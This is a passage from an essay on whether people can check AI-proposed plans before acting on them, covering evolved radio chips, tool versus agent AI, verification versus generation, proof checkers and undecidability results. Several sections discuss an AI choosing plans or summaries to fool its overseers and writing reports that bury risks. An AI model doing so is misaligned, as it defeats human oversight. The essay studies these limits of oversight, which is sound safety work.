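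A group at the University of Southern California (USC) produces similarly strange layouts without any neural network. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes a program by the doctoral student Vinay Chenna that divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny pixels. The program starts from a simple shape such as a spiral and adds or removes metal at random. After each change it runs a full simulation and keeps the change only if performance improves. A single component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts, and Chenna calculates that generating enough data to train a neural network on them would take decades.

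The manufacturer Tower Semiconductor has made these chips with its standard production process. The power amplifiers were more than 30 per cent efficient. Another design amplifies weak incoming signals. Each of its stages looks wrong by textbook standards, but together they outperform conventional designs. A reviewer who judged that amplifier one stage at a time would probably have rejected it. Chenna says the group cannot explain why the shapes work. His supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says he can't either.

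### What kind of explanation is missing

The chips obey known physics. The program's simulator solves the same equations of electromagnetism that other engineers use, and its predictions were accurate enough for the finished chips to work. Hashemi means that he lacks an explanation of why this shape works better than the alternatives, one that would help him draw the next shape by hand. Go professionals were in much the same position with AlphaGo's move 37.

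Thompson's circuit was harder to check because its simulation was wrong. Engineers knew about stray capacitance but had no good model of the particular effect the circuit used. They were still better off than the householder with the sketch of an air conditioner, who needed physics that would not be discovered for centuries.

Overseers who rely on a simulation may not know that it omits something important, because its output doesn't reveal the omission. Thompson and his colleague could tell that their simulation was wrong because they already had a working chip to compare it with. If they had run the simulation first, they would have thrown away a good circuit. Leaving out an effect can also make a bad design look good, and an overseer who has only the simulation would then approve it.

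Even an accurate simulation can confirm only the properties that someone checks. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) describes four antennas designed to reflect no more than a tenth of the incoming power within a target band, and simulations confirmed that they do. But a resistor could pass the same test by turning the power into heat, and a resistor is useless as an antenna. The four antennas may well radiate properly, but meeting the reflection target alone doesn't establish that. The designers plan to add radiation pattern, gain and efficiency as targets later, and to build the antennas and measure how far they depart from the simulation.

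Operating conditions raise the same problem. *End-to-End AI and Transfer Learning-Based Power Amplifier Synthesis* (2026) observes that most recent AI methods for such circuits either aim at a single design point or need computationally demanding simulations of many combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. Thompson proposed varying the same three things in 1996, using chips from separate batches at different temperatures and voltages. Chip designers have long known that they need to check these conditions, but someone overseeing a plan for an economy or an epidemic has no standard list of conditions to check.

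Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* argues that a circuit nobody fully understands is hard, and perhaps impossible, to verify fully. That is probably right about verifying it under all conditions, but people can answer some particular questions, as the reassurance about the long-term behaviour of Thompson's circuit shows. Even people who understand a design can overlook what it depends on. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. It reused guidance software that had worked for years on Ariane 4, but a number in the software overflowed because the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster. Investigators identified the fault within weeks, largely because engineers could follow the code line by line. Understanding a design makes its hidden conditions easier to find, but does not guarantee that people will find them in time.

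Engineers usually design circuits to be understandable from the start. Thompson explains that nobody can track every physical interaction between a circuit's parts while designing it on paper. Designers therefore divide the circuit into modules, restrict how the modules affect one another, and build larger modules from smaller ones. These restrictions make the design understandable, but they also rule out many designs that would work. Thompson dropped the restrictions to get his circuit, which he thought used much less silicon than a human designer would need.

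Engineers can put some of the restrictions back. According to Electronics For You, one mode of the Princeton system generates highly unconventional layouts for the best performance, while another generates more traditional layouts that are easier to analyse and debug. Overseers could similarly ask an AI for a plan they can follow, even if it is somewhat worse. How much worse it would be is an open question, and probably varies a great deal between fields. A plan restricted to a familiar style could also still have unfamiliar effects.

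### Surprising designs from simple searches

Simple search programs produced these devices, so they are not early examples of machines that plan better than people. Thompson's genetic algorithm was much less intelligent than Thompson. It had no built-in knowledge of electronics, and it found the circuit by making random changes and keeping the ones that scored well. Over 5,000 generations it ran about 250,000 tests, a minute fraction of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings. The USC program is similarly simple. It keeps only improvements, so it can stop at a design that no single change would improve, even if a better design exists. It still beat experienced engineers.

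A surprising design is weak evidence of a superhuman planner. Toby Bi, who uses inverse design to make circuits for light, told Harvard's engineering school that the optimisation often finds a structure "no human would have drawn". People might not have drawn it because it is beyond their understanding, or just because it is ugly and they had no reason to try it.

A simple search also produces no explanation of the designs it finds. Thompson's program held only strings and scores, and it never predicted what a circuit would do before testing it, so an overseer could not have learned from it why the unconnected cells mattered. A planner that designed the same circuit by reasoning, without trials, would need an accurate model of the chip's stray effects, and the overseer could at least ask about that model.

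Thompson's program could work without predictions because its failures did no harm. No configuration of the cells could damage the chip, so the computer could load any random string, test it for five seconds and discard it. In effect, the program conducted outcome review a quarter of a million times. Chenna's program and the Princeton networks replace most of the physical trials with simulated ones, and engineers then build and measure the most promising designs. If the simulator was wrong, they lose some time and a chip. Nobody can try out a vaccination campaign 250,000 times, so an AI that proposed one would have to get most of its evidence from a model, and anything the model left out would first be tested on the people affected.

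## If people can read the whole plan, why might they still miss the danger?

People can't rehearse a vaccination campaign on a real population, but they could have an AI write out its plan for one and then decide for themselves whether to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building AI this way in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the institute where Yudkowsky worked. Yudkowsky disagreed, and ten years later he argued more generally that people cannot make an AI's plan safe to carry out by reading it.

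### An AI that only makes suggestions

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores each one on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, as opposed to an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints the argument, says that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score well.

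A tool could misread a question and rank the wrong action first. But Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick people, since it wouldn't be trying to get that action carried out. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very capable tool would let people see its reasoning and predictions before anything happened.

Yudkowsky didn't completely deny that a tool would be safer, but he objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the word "summarise" conceals much of the difficulty. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, ending in positions that a formula has scored. Similarly, if an AI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people couldn't verify even that the protein folds into the predicted shape. The protein example is dated, because other programs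 can now predict the shape, and a laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape. But neither check would show that the protein cures cancer, or what else it does in the body.

Requiring plans that people can understand may not prevent harm. Yudkowsky gave an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the disease is certain to kill them soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The AI's answer was easy to understand. An AI that scored its answers by whether people's expectations came true could choose this one. If it scored them by results alone, it might tell people something false because believing it would lead them to the right result.

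*Tools versus agents* (2012), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that a plan to kill everyone would read like a list of errands, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. The list wouldn't state the plan's purpose. The overseers would depend on the AI's summary to learn what the errands would achieve together, so somebody has to define a good summary. If a good summary is one that people in the future will agree was good, then a plan to lobotomise everyone, summarised as "cure all humans", could score well, because the lobotomised people might agree to anything. Overseers can't solve this by picking the best of several sample summaries, since they don't know what the plans behind them would do. They could practise on toy problems with known answers, but a method that works on those may fail on plans that affect the whole future.

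Some commenters thought that Armstrong had tacitly assumed the tool was an agent. They argued that a tool reports the plan that would score highest if people carried it out, rather than choosing whichever report would lead to the highest score. Only an AI that chooses its reports for their effects would have a reason to mislead people. This is a fair defence of Karnofsky, but even an honest summary of a large plan leaves out nearly everything, and something has to determine what it includes.

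In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "genie" for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. He suggested that a genie could offer a preview, describing what it will do before doing it. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, asks how much a preview would help if the genie had slightly misunderstood what people value. The future is too large to describe fully in a short conversation, so the genie would have to point out the few details that matter. It can do this only if it already suspects that people might object to them. If it doesn't know where it is wrong about their values, it will probably leave out the fatal detail along with thousands of harmless ones. Similarly, according to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an AI that asks its user questions before and during a task has to recognise that there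 is something to ask about.

People may also stop reading the plans. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's critique said that at work he writes a program to answer some question and, once the answers prove reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. The reading guide adds that a daily check might be a small burden, but that requiring people to understand every decision could make an AI too slow to compete with less supervised ones. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern expects this sort of pressure to favour agents in general.

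### Yudkowsky's argument in steps

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Four of the entries deal with people who inspect an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Together they amount to roughly this argument:

1. A plan has its effects in the real world, which is enormous and only partly known to people.
2. The plans people most need from an AI are ones they could not have made themselves.
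3. Such a plan relies on something the AI knows and people don't, if only the fact that these steps lead to that result.
4. People who lack this knowledge cannot work out everything the plan will do by reading it.
5. The AI may want something its overseers don't want, and may choose its plan to fool them.

**Conclusion:** No plan is both powerful enough to meet the need and something that people can make safe by checking it first.

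Yudkowsky has in mind the need for a "pivotal act", one that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is an AI that destroys every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it shows roughly how much power an AI would need.

Hardly anyone disputes that the world is large and partly unknown, but the step from what the AI knows to what people can't work out is weaker. Someone who can't open a safe may lack only the combination, and can open it once given the numbers. Similarly, people who could never have thought of a plan may easily understand it once they have read it and heard the reasons. The argument holds only if the AI has a kind of knowledge that the plan and its explanation don't convey. To support this, Yudkowsky returns to the example of the air conditioner, this time in the 13th century.

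Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has debated Yudkowsky for years, replied to the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks it is very unclear whether AI systems will be so alien. They might understand much the same things as people, only slightly better, or understand less but think much faster. They might gain scientific knowledge through reasoning and inquiry that human scientists would recognise, in which case they could presumably show their work. The evidence from existing systems is mixed. Grandmasters could appreciate AlphaZero's ideas after studying its lines, but Hossein Hashemi can't explain his group's radio chips.

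The argument also sets too high a standard by requiring people to foresee everything a plan will do, which nobody can do even for plans made by people. Overseers need to rule out disasters, and most unforeseen effects are not disasters. A town council can't list all the effects of a new bridge, but it can be confident that the bridge won't start an epidemic.

An AI that wanted to fool its overseers could choose a plan whose disastrous effects they would miss. Much of the argument therefore depends on the AI being hostile, or at least indifferent and willing to deceive. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that researchers typically picture advanced AI as the mind of a goal-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. An AI that isn't like that may have no motive to fool anyone, but some risk remains even without a motive. Thompson's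 genetic algorithm exploited stray electrical effects because the score didn't discourage it, and an AI that searches hard for a plan with a high P could likewise sacrifice anything that P leaves out.

Yudkowsky remarks that people couldn't be sure of seeing through a plan even if it came from a hostile human no cleverer than themselves. Bernard Madoff's fraud supports this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission looked into his investment business several times before it collapsed in 2008, but failed to discover that his trades didn't exist. Yet Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, had concluded that Madoff's reported returns were impossible, and he took his findings to the commission in 2000. The case suggests that checking for deception can work but is unreliable.

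Yudkowsky also concludes that any plan people can fully check is too weak to be worth having. Whether he is right depends on what the plan needs to accomplish. Christiano rejects the idea that any single act has to be pivotal. Well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up resources that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. People could examine many of these contributions separately. He also expects early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, with many people involved at first.

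If he is right, overseers would usually face many modest plans rather than one enormous plan that nobody could have written. They would still have to work out what these plans do together, as with the cells of Thompson's circuit. But the claim that checkable work is worthless seems too strong, even before looking at particular fields.

### Is it easier to check than to invent?

Christiano's main reply is that the argument doesn't fit practical experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Verification means checking a solution, and generation means producing one. He gives examples from several fields. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the observations much more easily than they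 could have invented it. It is much easier to tell that somebody has built a good graphics chip or quantum computer than to build one.

These examples are convincing, but several involve reviewing outcomes. Christiano says the quantum computer case is completely clear if people can run experiments on the computer. He thinks they could also evaluate the design and manufacturing process more easily than they could produce them, though he has less experience with that. For software, his reviewers can use the program, ask for clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. An overseer who must approve a plan before anyone carries it out can ask for explanations but can't try out the actual result.

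Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. NP includes P, the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, so that some answers are easy to check and hard to find, but nobody has proved it.

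Rubik's Cube is a good illustration, and one that Yudkowsky used in his reply to Karnofsky for a different purpose. Suppose the question is whether someone can solve a scrambled cube in 20 turns or fewer. The evidence for "yes" is a list of turns, and a child can check it by making them. Finding the list is much harder. The standard cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and it took mathematicians some 30 years to establish that 20 turns are always enough and sometimes necessary. (Strictly speaking, NP is about how the work grows with the size of the puzzle, so the question has to cover cubes with more and more squares on each side.)

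Now suppose the answer is "no" because some position can't be solved in 19 turns. No single list of turns can prove this, because a proof has to rule out every list of 19, either one by one or with an argument that covers many at once. The definition of NP guarantees short evidence only for "yes" answers.

The same thing happens when people look for danger in a plan. Anyone who finds a circumstance in which the plan would cause a disaster can describe it, and the overseers can check whether the description is right. If the plan is safe, there is no such circumstance to point to. An AI assistant can report a missing consideration for people to examine, but if it reports that nothing is missing, they have only its word. So even if Christiano is right that a danger is easy to recognise once somebody has pointed it out, overseers may have no easy way to confirm that a plan has none.

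John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that people draw the wrong lesson from NP. Its questions are by definition the ones whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so the fact that checking is easier than inventing in NP doesn't show that it is easier elsewhere. Most real problems don't have answers that are easy to check. When Wentworth shops for a refrigerator, for example, he would like to know which one is best for him according to his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a procedure that would test this. An AI could give him a purported mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was the best. The proof would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right.

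A participant objected that the discussion was mixing up two kinds of difficulty. Some questions are exact but still hard to check. If a computer reports that a large logic puzzle has exactly 1,048,212 solutions, producing one of them doesn't show that the count is right. The refrigerator problem is different because nobody has written down an exact question. The objection is correct, and it makes Wentworth's example more worrying for overseers, because a faster computer helps with counting solutions but not with deciding what to ask.

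Wentworth extends the refrigerator example to the rest of his house. He believes that if he researched a random object in depth, such as the desk, the keyboard or the chair, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed. He has often had a sore neck at a desk and only later realised that the chair and screen forced him to hold his head at an awkward angle. Because buyers don't know to look for such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

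Another of his examples is an air conditioner. A portable model with a single hose uses air from the room to cool its hot coil, then blows that air out of the window. Warm air from outside leaks into the house to replace it. Buyers standing in front of the machine feel a cold breeze and are satisfied. Wentworth and Christiano have argued about how bad these machines are. Unlike the 11th-century householder, the buyers know that the machine cools, but they can miss a side effect in the next room.

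Critics answered that checking something can be easier than building it without being easy. Someone who can't find every flaw in a refrigerator would find it far harder to build a better one, and people benefit from buying things they couldn't make. This is true, and it is a good reason to expect AI advice to be useful. Wentworth replied that his argument doesn't require most properties to be hard to check. If people's survival depends on a system having one property that is hard to check, being able to check the others isn't enough to keep them safe.

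Both sides seem right about different questions. Whether people gain from delegating work to somebody more capable depends on whether checking the work is easier than inventing it. To delegate safely, they must also be able to check it well enough, and how well is enough depends on what happens when they make a mistake. A bad chair causes a sore neck, which the owner can remedy, so a buyer can be wrong about hundreds of household objects and still benefit greatly overall. An overseer may not survive being wrong about one plan.

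### What a proof checker can do

Checking has gone best in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. One was the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

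In Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks whether it does. The kernel works without any expertise in the theorem's subject, and its result doesn't depend on where the proof is heading, how brilliant the idea was or whether the author is honest. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to follow the proof. Human review is less dependable. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the gap.

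The same check works however hard the theorem is. If an AI uses Lean to prove a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, they can be confident that the proof is right even if they find it hard to follow. This is a counterexample to the idea that people can check only what is too weak to be useful. A claim about infinitely many cases can also sometimes have a proof short enough to check, though a short proof isn't guaranteed to exist. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a theorem doesn't stop anybody from building a dangerous AI, but this reply defends only the narrower claim about pivotal acts.

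People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, to make sure they express what was intended. This is much less work than reading the proof, but it takes care. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. If they had got a condition wrong, the program might have proved a different, easier theorem, and the kernel would have accepted the proof because it only checks proofs against the statement it is given.

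In engineering, an overlooked requirement can leave a danger in place. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it usually exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, computer scientists published a proof that this exchange was secure. In 2017, the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which reset a counter and let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The proof was still correct, because it established that the key would stay secret, and the attack did not reveal the key. But it didn't include the requirement that a device install the key only once, because nobody had thought to write that down.

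### Stating that a plan does no serious harm

To use a proof checker on a plan, overseers would need a formal statement of the property they care about. Mathematicians have usually agreed on the statement of a conjecture long before anyone proves it, but nobody has a comparable statement of "this plan does no serious harm".

One reason is that harm is hard to define. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Yudkowsky, quotes the Open-Source Wish Project's "Wish For Immortality 1.1", an attempt to word a wish without loopholes. Among other things, it specifies an apparently normal version of the wisher's current body containing their current mental state, a rate of healing measured against the average for available medicine, and protection from any illness that causes disability or pain for more than ten consecutive days. These clauses cover only one person's health. A definition of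 serious harm for a whole society would be much longer, and an omission would be hard to spot.

Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 clarifying that his point was about how much information it takes to specify what people value, and that he was not claiming a superintelligence would fail to understand it. An advanced AI might well write a better definition of harm than any committee. But the overseers would then have to judge that definition, and they would face the same problem as Wentworth with the proof about his refrigerator.

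A proof about a plan applies only to a model of the world, so, like a simulation, it can't reveal dangers that the model omits. In 1930, even an engineer with unlimited mathematical talent could have validly proved that a refrigerator's coolant was harmless by using a model that left out the ozone layer, which the coolant would later damage.

Even with a perfect model of the world and an agreed definition of safety, a claim that the plan is safe would have to cover every circumstance the plan might meet. Theorems about computation show that no single method can settle such questions for all programs, though particular plans may still have proofs. A checker can judge each step of a formal proof on its own. Most arguments about what a policy will do to an economy can't be checked this way, because whether one step is reasonable depends on how the reader understands the others.

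Formal checking works well for some dangers. When Paris opened a driverless metro line in 1998, its engineers had proved that the safety-critical software met its specification. They could do this because the worst harm is easy to define (two trains in the same stretch of track) and the software has to account for only a small part of the world. Overseers of an AI's vaccination campaign could demand proof that its scheduling program never assigns anyone more than the permitted dose or sends out a batch after its expiry date. But such proofs cover only the failures that somebody has listed. If an AI plans using knowledge that people lack, the failures that surprise them will most likely be ones nobody listed.

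### Knowing that it works and knowing that it is safe

Even a perfect proof that a plan will succeed doesn't show whether people should carry it out. Suppose an AI produced a fast method for finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Checking that it works would be easy, because anybody can multiply the factors back together. The method would also let people break much of the encryption that protects banks and private messages. Checking the factors would not reveal that danger, because it comes from what people would do with the method.

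When a planner explains why its plan will work, it tends to focus on the steps that produce the intended result. An explanation of how a compressor cools a room doesn't need to mention what happens to the gas after the owner throws the machine away. To learn whether a plan is safe, overseers have to ask about the effects that don't contribute to its success, which far outnumber those that do.

People can also know what something does without knowing how it works. They used willow bark against pain long before anyone could explain its effect, and they had good evidence that it was reasonably safe because many people had taken it and been fine. Nobody could have got that evidence by reading a description of the bark.

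Yudkowsky adds that overseers' own minds are among the things people understand poorly. People are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and mania, so a plan, or the report presenting it, might influence readers in ways they wouldn't understand even if shown. The extreme version of this idea is speculative. An optical illusion persists after the viewer learns about it, but it doesn't make anyone approve a plan. Ordinary persuasion is a more immediate concern, because a report written to win approval could emphasize the benefits and describe the risks in dull language without including any false statements.

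### Rejecting whatever nobody understands

An overseer might reject any plan, or any step of a plan, that people don't understand. This rule fully removes the danger in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, because that danger exists only for people who approve plans on trust. A householder who can't see why the machine would cool the house sends the stranger away and is no worse off than before.

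But the rule also rejects the plans for which people most wanted a superhuman planner. It would have rejected Thompson's circuit and the radio chips from Princeton and USC, all of which work. In 2012, a commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that driving directions are probably harmless, but that most of the benefit of an advanced AI would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really knowing why. By following one of those plans, the commenter warned, people might "unknowingly take over the world" on the AI's behalf.

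Stricter review stops more dangerous plans, but it also stops more good ones. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous. Ordinary reviewers catch 90 of the dangerous plans and approve half of the good ones, so they let through 10 dangerous plans and 4,950 good ones. Stricter reviewers, who reject whatever they don't understand, catch 99 of the dangerous plans but approve only a tenth of the good ones. They let through 1 dangerous plan (90% fewer) and 990 good ones (80% fewer).

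To regain the lost benefits, the stricter reviewers would have to consider 50,000 plans, and 5 dangerous ones would get through. The rule would then halve the number of disasters but require five times as much reading. It makes people much safer only if they are willing to give up most of what the AI could offer. That may well be sensible when a single disaster would be irreversible, but it is harder to keep to when a competitor is approving half of its plans.

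Overseers could apply the rule more selectively, by insisting on understanding a plan when a mistake would be irreversible and accepting some mystery when a mistake would do little harm. A radio chip that nobody can explain is tolerable because engineers can measure its output signal and its power is a fraction of a watt, but an unexplained ingredient in a vaccine for a whole country is not. To sort plans this way, people need to know roughly how far each plan's effects could reach, which is easier to judge for a chip in a laboratory than for advice to a government.

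The rule also relies on people noticing that they don't understand something. The householder can tell that he doesn't understand the air conditioner, but the errands in Armstrong's example are each easy to understand. Overseers know what it means to fund a laboratory or email a politician, so they could approve every item on the list without realising that they had no idea what the list was for.

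## Is predicting a plan's effects impossible in principle?

Better-informed overseers would understand more plans, but some computer scientists argue from theorems about what one program can find out about another that no amount of knowledge could be enough. The theorems are correct, but they rule out much less than people often conclude from them. Chaos limits foresight more seriously, and it limits the AI as well as its overseers.

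### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds up a list of numbers stops at the end of the list. One that tries to print the final digit of pi, an example from Quanta Magazine (2025), never stops, because there is no final digit. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. To know whether it stops, you would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

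In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can take any program, together with its input, and always report correctly whether the program will stop. A modern version of his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written such a checker, H.
2. Use H to write a new program, D. Given any program P, D first runs H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own code as input.
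3. If H returns "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own code. If H returns "stops", D runs forever, and if H returns "runs forever", D stops.

H is wrong about D either way, so no checker can be right about every program. Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about a program's output. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "fire". Take any program T, discard its output, and add an instruction to print "fire" once T has finished. The combined program prints "fire" exactly when T stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. According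 to the Alignment Forum's entry on *Rice's Theorem*, one corollary is that no fully general procedure can tell whether code is free of bugs.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to dangerous AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagined a function Harm(R, D) that returns TRUE if running a program R on data D about the world would harm people. They then wrote a program called HaltHarm, which first runs a program T on an input I, in isolation so that T itself can't hurt anyone, and then runs a subroutine that harms people. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would show whether T stops, but Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so Harm cannot exist.

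The researchers extended their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world. They concluded that nobody can build a control system that lets a program run if and only if it is harmless.

In this proof, everyone knows that the second instruction is harmful, and the only question is whether the machine will reach it. Overseers who read Armstrong's list of errands, by contrast, know that the AI will run every errand but don't know whether the result will be harmful. The theorem would hold even if people could recognise harm perfectly, so it isn't evidence about how well they can.

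Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to using Rice's theorem here because it covers only outputs. Two programs might produce the same harmless answer even though one of them first wrote a secret into its memory and erased it. That program is unsafe if somebody can read the memory, so safety can depend on more than outputs. Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but this doesn't help overseers much. A program could run T first and then write the secret in a part of memory that T can't reach. To know whether the secret ever appears there, the overseers would again have to know whether T stops.

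Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cites Rice's theorem but also turns the point about Deep Blue's moves into a short proof. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is, which the definition of a superintelligence rules out. The proof has a gap, because a person can predict the moves of a chess engine that makes no random choices by running an exact copy of it, without getting any better at chess.

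The proof also concerns predicting every decision, whereas overseers only need to rule out disasters. Yampolskiy concludes that "100% safe AI" will always be impossible, which may be true, though engineers can't promise 100 per cent safety for a bridge either. He accepts that people can make useful statistical predictions about superhuman AI.

### What the theorems leave open

Turing and Rice proved that no single procedure can be right about every program, but an overseer has to judge a particular plan. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

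A plan for filling a reservoir is a slightly less trivial example. While the water is below 80 metres, the operators let in enough to raise it by 1 metre, then measure again. If nothing else changes the level, the plan must stop, because the water rises by 1 metre each time. The plan also can't take the water above 81 metres, because the operators never add any once it has reached 80. This proof covers every starting level, and no simulation is needed.

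Some particular programs are extremely hard to judge, though. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", which are the programs of a given size that print the most symbols before stopping. Size here means the number of internal states in a very simple kind of computer. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state program that prints 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. To prove that no other five-state program prints more before stopping, someone had to show that each one either prints no more than 4,098 symbols or never stops. When Alfonseca and colleagues published their article, about 40 programs were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The question was answerable, but answering it took 35 years, even though each program is short enough to fit on one line.

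Overseers can avoid such programs by requiring the AI to write its plans in a restricted language. Suppose the language has only two instructions, "send *n* doses to clinic *c*" and "repeat the previous instruction *k* times", where *n* and *k* are fixed numbers. Nobody can write HaltHarm in this language. Every plan in it stops, and a checker can multiply and add to find how many doses each clinic will receive.

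Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose a more general version for AI systems. Engineers would prove that the starting components have some desired property, then combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build an endless variety of systems without checking each one from scratch.

A plan can be simple enough to write in a restricted language even if the AI needs unrestricted computation to devise it. An AI may need such computation to work out a good vaccination schedule, for example, but the schedule itself is still a table of dates, places and quantities. Alfonseca and colleagues overlook this distinction when they reject restricted languages as too weak for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER adds that designers could build the AI itself so that it can't run arbitrary programs.

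Limiting the number of steps also removes the obstacle. If HaltHarm may run T for at most a million steps, a checker can run T for a million steps in isolation and see whether it stops. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation. Suppose a controller reads ten on-off sensors at every step. There are 1,024 possible readings for one step and about a billion sequences of readings for three steps, which a computer can go through. For thirty steps there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences, more than any computer will ever be able to go through.

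People can also remove a limit on steps by accident. Melo and colleagues note that operators can make a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, end its answer after a fixed length. But if somebody builds an agent that calls the model again and again, the system may run forever. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of calls ensures that the system eventually stops.

Overseers could also let a checker return "don't know" and reject any plan that gets this answer. Such a checker need never be wrong, but Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, show that it must miss some things that people can prove. They construct a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker returns "this stops", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A checker that is never wrong can't return "this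 stops", so the program does stop. People who trust the checker can therefore be sure that the program stops, but the checker can never return that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for planning problems. This limitation is real but probably small, since somebody has to build such a case out of the checker's own code.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such restrictions only move the problem. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may be impractically long. But he argues that no procedure can settle whether a safety property holds across all finite systems, or whether it will survive the next change an arbitrary system makes to its own code.

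An overseer with one fixed plan doesn't need either of these guarantees. The argument is stronger against a plan that lets the AI rewrite itself, because the overseer would be approving programs that nobody has written yet. The overseer could require a separate proof for each new version. This is possible in principle but would probably slow the AI down a great deal.

### Errors that double

These theorems are about programs, but some physical objects behave like programs. Quanta Magazine describes an imaginary pinball machine, devised by the physicist Cristopher Moore, in which the ball carries out a computation as it bounces off the bumpers. The ball leaves the machine when the computation ends. No general procedure can determine, for every arrangement of bumpers, whether the ball will ever come out, even if the player knows exactly where it started.

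In real pinball, nobody knows exactly where the ball started. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that each time the ball hits a disk, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. A system is chaotic if small errors grow exponentially like this.

Suppose an error doubles at every step. If it starts at size *e*, it has size *e* × 2ⁿ after *n* steps, and it fills the whole range of possibilities (size 1) when

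*n* = log₂(1/*e*)

For an initial error of one part in 10¹⁰, this takes about 33 steps. Measuring a million times more precisely, to one part in 10¹⁶, adds only about 20 steps. To double the 33 steps to 66, the planner would need to measure to one part in 10²⁰.

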